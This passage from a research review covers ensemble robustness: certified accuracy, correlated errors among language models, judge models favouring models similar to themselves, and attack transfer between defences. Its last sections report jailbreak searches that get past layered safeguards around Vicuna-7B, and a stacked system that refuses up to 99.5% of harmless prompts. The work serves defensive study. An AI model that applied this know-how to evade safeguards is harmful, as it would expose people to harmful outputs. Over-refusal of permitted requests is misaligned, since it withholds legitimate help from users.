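
Suppose two members have gradients of length 1, an average gap of 0.6 and $\beta = 0.5$, and the radius is 0.5. If the cosine between the gradients is 0.5, the left side is 0.56, which is below the gap, so the ensemble is certifiably robust. If the gradients point the same way, the left side is 0.63, which is above the gap, and the guarantee fails. Yang and colleagues also proved that an ensemble is more certifiably robust than its members if the members are smooth enough.

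Their training method, diversity-regularised training (DRT), follows from these conditions. For each pair of members that both classify a noisy image correctly, it penalises the length of the sum of their gradients and rewards large gaps. Unlike a penalty on the cosine alone, this also discourages long gradients. Each result below for three networks uses averaged probabilities:

| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
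|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, Gaussian | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Three networks, Gaussian | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Three networks, Gaussian and DRT | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |
| One network, SmoothAdv | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| Three networks, SmoothAdv | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| Three networks, SmoothAdv and DRT | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |
| One network, MACER | 55.6% | 35.0% | 23.4% | 17.5% |

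With Gaussian training on CIFAR-10, plain averaging gained more than two points at five of the nine radii Yang and colleagues tested, so they are too pessimistic there in calling its gains negligible, usually less than 2%. DRT added much more at large radii. But one network trained with MACER, a method that directly enlarges the certified radius, performed about as well as three networks with Gaussian training and DRT. On ImageNet, DRT raised the certified accuracy of SmoothAdv ensembles at radius 2.5 from 26.2% to 29.0% but lowered their accuracy on clean images from 55.2% to 49.8%.

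The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. Smoothing with noise $\sigma$ guarantees a $\beta$ of $2/\sigma^2$, and the gap $\bar m$ can't exceed 1, so the sufficient condition can't hold beyond a radius of about $0.71\sigma$. The largest $\sigma$ in the experiments was 1, yet DRT helped most at radii of 1.5 and above. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition becomes coarse at large radii, and they calculated the certificates by ordinary randomised smoothing. DRT also shrinks each member's gradients, so it may work partly by making the members themselves more robust.

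### Results from 2025 and 2026

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combined five networks, each distilled from a teacher at a different temperature. In some versions, the networks also trained with different amounts of noise. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the best version had 51% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, compared with 37% for one Gaussian-trained network and 46% for SWEEN, a weighted ensemble from 2020. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, with $\sigma = 0.125$ and radius 0.3, the figures were 26%, 13% and 18%.

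CEAR improves on these two baselines but not on the best earlier results. At radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, its highest certified accuracy at any noise level was 25%, while Yang and colleagues reported 34.8% for one SmoothAdv network and 39.5% for three networks trained with DRT. Sadig and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR and 96.56% against one smoothed network. This comparison is biased towards CEAR, because the attacks on the single network were made directly against it, while those on CEAR were made against one member at a time.

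*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) studies smoothed majority votes using PAC-Bayesian bounds on their error on new data.

Certificates can also cover tampering with the training data. In one such design, each member trains on a separate part of the data, so a changed label affects only one member. But adding members can weaken the guarantee. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), an ensemble of kernel regressions on MNIST was certified against 356 changed labels with 12 members but only 82 with 1,200. The paper suggests that dividing the data too finely wastes the robustness of an already strong base classifier.

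### Certified gains and measured gains

For ensembles of robustly trained networks, averaging improves certified accuracy by about as much as it improves accuracy under attack. These results are for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5:

| Ensemble | Type of result | One network | Ensemble | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saligrama and Leclerc, 8 adversarially trained | PGD | 68.7% | 73.1% | 4.4 |
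| Horváth and colleagues, 10 Gaussian | Certified | 42.2% | 49.8% | 7.6 |
| Horváth and colleagues, 10 SmoothAdv | Certified | 46.0% | 45.8% | −0.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, 3 SmoothAdv | Certified | 54.4% | 57.8% | 3.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, 3 SmoothAdv with DRT | Certified | 54.4% | 60.2% | 5.8 |

Early tests of ensembles without adversarial training showed much larger gains, but many of these shrank or vanished under better attacks. Better attacks cannot overturn a valid certificate within its radius, but the certificate covers only the stated norm. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

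The guarantees are also weak at the budget most tests use. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. The ten SmoothAdv networks of Horváth and colleagues had 25.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75, while CEAT's three small networks had 51.75% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Part of the gap arises because the $\ell_2$ certificate also covers perturbations outside the $\ell_\infty$ budget, such as a large change to a few pixels.

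## Shared weaknesses across separately built models and safeguards

In most of the ensembles described so far, one group trained all the members on one dataset. A developer could instead combine models from different companies, or surround one model with several kinds of safeguard, and hope that their mistakes differ. Nobody controls the training of all those models, so the developer can't use the training penalties that make members differ and has to rely on whatever diversity already exists.

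### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer if models guess at random | Same wrong answer, measured |
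|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

Two models guessing at random would agree less often on the Hugging Face leaderboard than on HELM, because most Hugging Face questions have ten options and HELM questions have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance would predict. One pair on HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

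Common origins explain part of the agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement between two models, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for these factors. On HELM, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models.

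An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), examined the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. If the models had guessed randomly among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question.

Agreement on wrong answers does not reveal how often two models fail on the same question in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that covers both:

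$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{K-1}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models choose the same option, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and $K$ is the number of options. The term $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two models that are as accurate as these but err independently. If two models are each right on 60% of ten-option questions, independent errors would make them agree 37.8% of the time. If they agree 60% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.36. It would be 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical answers.

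They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. In these comparisons, $\kappa$ rose with accuracy, so the trend does not come from developers releasing several versions of one model.

Question difficulty probably explains little of the trend toward more similar errors in better models. These models fail mainly on hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions. A mistake in the answer key would also make errors look similar, because models that gave the correct answer would all be marked wrong for the same choice. Goel and colleagues could not establish the trend's cause. It was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in models without that training.

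### Votes and checks by several models

Shared wrong answers are particularly damaging to a vote. Suppose six of fifteen models answer a question correctly. If the other nine divide evenly among three wrong options, the correct answer wins six votes to three. If eight of the nine choose the same wrong option, the correct answer loses eight to six.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote of fifteen models on multiple-choice legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

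The vote may also have done poorly because it gave every model equal weight, so weak models could outvote the best one. However, a developer needs labelled questions to find out which model is best. The paper also concludes that no rule for combining answers without labels could recover the models' collective knowledge, but a test of one rule can't establish this. Its evidence for that collective knowledge is that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence, because with four options per question, fifteen random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

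A model is also a less reliable check on another model when the two are similar. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers using their own answers as the key. A wrong answer that matched the marker's own mistake counted as correct, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marker. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge free-text answers from 39 others. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). Each judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

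Diversity still has to be weighed against accuracy, as it did in the small networks that Wood and colleagues studied. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. Firms collectively hired the best candidates when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection of models, but also more accurate.

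In a related simulation, up to twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of the applicants for the same job. With twenty independent rankings, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used twenty different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors may not explain all of the difference.

### The fewest attacks that compromise a pool

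The firms in this example do not vote. Each relies on its own model, and an attacker could send a different input to each. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure for this situation. Systemic adversarial robustness, or SAR, is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a stated share $s$ of a pool of $M$ models, divided by $M$:

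$$\mathrm{SAR}_s = \frac{1}{M}\,\min\Big\{|V| \;:\; \Big|\bigcup_{x' \in V} C(x')\Big| \ge sM\Big\}$$

$V$ is a set of altered versions of one input, all within the attacker's budget, and $C(x')$ is the set of models that the version $x'$ fools. If no such set of versions can reach the required share, SAR is defined as 1.

Suppose five models are open to these three attacks and no others:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
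|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | fooled | fooled | | | |
| Attack B | | fooled | fooled | fooled | |
| Attack C | | | fooled | fooled | fooled |

Attack B or C alone compromises 60% of the pool, so SAR at that share is 1/5, or 0.2. Compromising all five models takes both A and C, so SAR is 2/5, or 0.4. If each attack fooled only one model, compromising the whole pool would take five attacks and SAR would be 1. Testing each model individually wouldn't distinguish the two pools, because every model in both is vulnerable to some attack.

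SAR also differs from the robustness of a voting ensemble. It adds up the damage from several inputs, whereas an attack on a voting ensemble has to fool enough members with a single input. If one attack fools only models 1 and 2, another only models 3 and 4, and a third only model 5, the three together compromise the whole pool. A majority vote still survives each attack, since at least three models are right each time. Attack B in the table fools three models at once, which is enough to defeat a vote between two classes.

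Finding the smallest set of attacks is a version of the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore approximate this set with a search that adds one attack at a time, each aimed at the models not yet compromised. If the search began with attack B in the five-model example, it would then need both A and C to compromise models 1 and 5, giving 0.6 instead of 0.4.

The search can also miss attacks that exist, so its result is an upper bound on the true SAR. They proved that if every step finds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible coverage, the estimated number of attacks $\hat k$ and the true minimum $k^*$ satisfy

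$$k^* \le \hat k \le \Big(1 + \frac{\ln \tau}{\alpha}\Big)k^*$$

where $\tau$ is the number of models to compromise. For a pool of eight, even a perfect search at every step ($\alpha = 1$) guarantees only that the estimate is at most 3.1 times the minimum. In practice $\alpha$ is unknown, so the theorem does not give error bars for the measurements.

### Pools of digit classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first measured three pools of twenty classifiers trained on handwritten digits. In the least diverse pool, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The second pool added differences in training data and settings, and the third also mixed several architectures. At a budget of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, the third pool had a much higher SAR than the other two, and it kept its advantage at larger budgets.

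Diversity may not be the only cause. Most networks in the third pool were convolutional, and their mean accuracy was 99.2%, compared with 98.0% and 98.3% in the other pools. If they were also harder to attack individually, this alone could raise SAR, which is set to 1 whenever the search can't reach the required share.

A second experiment gives better evidence that models can come to share weaknesses without becoming individually weaker. All twenty networks in the mixed pool were trained further on 240,000 digit images labelled by one teacher network. Afterwards, it took substantially fewer attacks to compromise 85% of them, though attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before. But the networks now shared both the new images and the teacher's labels, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

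### Language models trained on common teachers

Developers often train language models on text that a stronger model has written. To test whether this gives models common weaknesses, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used one pool of eight models from five developers and another of five Qwen models and one Llama model. They trained the models first on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, then on text from Claude Opus 4.6. An attack compromised a model if an automatic classifier judged the model's answer to a harmful request to be harmful. These are the mean numbers of attacks the search needed per request:

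| Pool and share compromised | Original models | After the first teacher | After the second teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models, all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

The number fell after each round of training. The first teacher accounted for most of the decline in the pool of eight, and the second for most of the decline in the pool of six. In the pool of six, about one attack per request was enough to compromise half of the models even before the additional training.

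These averages don't show how much of the decline comes from shared weaknesses. Further training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, whichever teacher it learns from. A model that no attack could compromise before training may then become vulnerable, which lowers SAR even if the models' weaknesses overlap no more than before. Suppose the search can't compromise all eight models for half of the requests, so it counts eight attacks for each of these, and the other requests need an average of 2.8. The mean is then 5.4, close to the measured value for the original models, even if no request takes five attacks.

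In a third pool, made up of ten smaller models, SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1's text, while the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3%. The larger fall in SAR suggests that the models' weaknesses also overlapped more, but does not prove it, because the two measures need not change in proportion.

Other search methods also found lower robustness after training. But in one of those checks, the researchers selected requests separately for the original and retrained models, so their results are not directly comparable. The paper also reports averages over 100 requests for its main experiment, but its list of settings for that search gives 25 requests from a different collection.

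### Defences trained for the same kind of robustness

Separately built defences can also share weaknesses because they have the same goal. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested whether an attack made against one image defence also works on others of the same type. They used 500 images that every system in a comparison had classified correctly, and they set the attack budget at 4/255 because larger changes can lower accuracy simply by degrading the image.

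The results differed sharply between the two types of image-classification defence. Purifiers, which try to remove the perturbation before an ordinary network classifies the image, shared most of their weaknesses. Attacks made against one purifier succeeded against filtering, compression and image-generation purifiers 80.4% of the time on average. Transfer between adversarially trained classifiers was much rarer:

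| Adversarially trained classifier | Success of direct attacks | Average success of attacks made against the other three |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 7.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 9.8% |
| Swin-B | 32.4% | 4.7% |

Attacks transferred between these classifiers succeeded only 12% to 23% as often as direct ones, so the paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", overstates the risk for them, though it fits the purifiers. This doesn't rule out an attack that works on all four classifiers at once.

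Architecture alone does not explain which attacks transfer. Attacks made against an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and attacks in the opposite direction succeeded 5.6% of the time. Some attacks between adversarially trained networks with different architectures transferred more often, up to 13.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, which they say makes different networks sensitive to similar parts of the image.

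Their purifier test probably overstates how much separately built systems have in common, because every purifier fed the same classifier. They used one classifier to isolate the effect of the purifier, and they argue that sharing it doesn't guarantee that attacks will transfer, since attacks made against weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones. But two companies would normally use different classifiers as well as different purifiers, which could reduce transfer.

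The purifier result also weakens the case for switching between defences at random. If a system randomly chose one of the tested purifiers for each image, an attack prepared against a similar purifier would still succeed about 80% of the time on average. The study did not test transfer between defences of different types, such as from a purifier to an adversarially trained classifier.

### Layers of safeguards around one language model

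Companies often protect a language model with several safeguards, assuming that one will catch what another misses. Together they form an ensemble that blocks a request if any member does. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this assumption with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak built-in protection.

Researchers searched separately for prompts that drew harmful answers from the unprotected model and from the model with each safeguard, then ran all 800 resulting prompts through every safeguard. The safeguard being tested explained 97.7% of the variance in success rate, while the safeguard targeted in the search explained 0.7%. When the strongest safeguard, a separate guard model that classifies prompts and answers, was excluded, the figures were 66.7% and 8.5%.

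Prompts made against one safeguard therefore worked about as well against most of the others. This looks like evidence of a shared weakness, but most of the safeguards had hardly intervened:

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, of 800 | Answers identical to the unprotected model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Classifier reading an early layer | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
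| Filter for unusual characters and words | 7 | 793 | 72.8% |
| Classifier reading a middle layer | 30 | 770 | 71.1% |
| Added instruction to refuse | 0 | 3 | 71.3% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 0 | 0 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 14 | 1.4% |

The first two safeguards in the table after "None" blocked nothing, so they failed on exactly the same prompts as each other and as the unprotected model, giving a correlation of 1 between the failures of any two of the three. A prompt that works against one safeguard will work against the other because neither stops it, and an attacker does not need to find a common flaw. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in every such comparison.

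Counting blocked prompts is not enough to identify inactive safeguards. With Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily, the classifier reading a middle layer blocked 514 of 800 prompts. Its failures still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model, because almost none of the blocked prompts would have succeeded without it.

They also asked whether the same harmful requests get past different safeguards when the attacker can write a new prompt for each safeguard. On Vicuna, the correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two independent searches against the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.62, so no pair clearly exceeded that baseline. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and adjusting for this reduced the average correlation between pairs by 71%.

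### Attacking the assembled stack

Neither comparison gives the success rate of an attacker who targets the whole stack, but Alotaibi and Ahmed measured it. With all six safeguards in place but no guard model, the attacker obtained harmful answers to 57.3% of the requests, compared with 64.7% against the strongest of the six alone. All six had failed separately on 47.3% of the requests, which would have predicted a lower success rate against the stack. With the guard model included, the full stack allowed 2.3% and the guard model alone 3.0%, too small a difference to show whether the other six layers helped.

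They attribute the gap between 47.3% and 57.3% to interactions between the safeguards, some of which change the text that later ones receive. The randomness of the searches probably accounts for much of the gap. Suppose six safeguards do nothing, and a search succeeds on a given request 90% of the time. Six separate searches, one against each safeguard, would all succeed only 53% of the time, but one search against the whole stack would succeed 90% of the time. The two text filters blocked almost nothing and had little opportunity to interact, yet as a pair they showed a similar gap, with 72% measured and 65% predicted.

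The guard model's strength also depended on the type of attack. It let through harmful answers to 3% of the requests under the original search, but 19% under a different kind of search that tried about a thirtieth as many candidates. The other safeguards all did better against the new search. A developer who used only one type of attack to choose which safeguards to keep could therefore overestimate the guard model.

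Each additional layer can also block legitimate requests. Vicuna alone refused 8% of a set of 100 harmless prompts, while the seven-layer stack refused 83%. When the safeguards ran one at a time, only 60% of the prompts were refused in at least one run, so some refusals arose only when safeguards were combined. On another 400 harmless prompts, the refusal rate rose from 16% to 99.5%.
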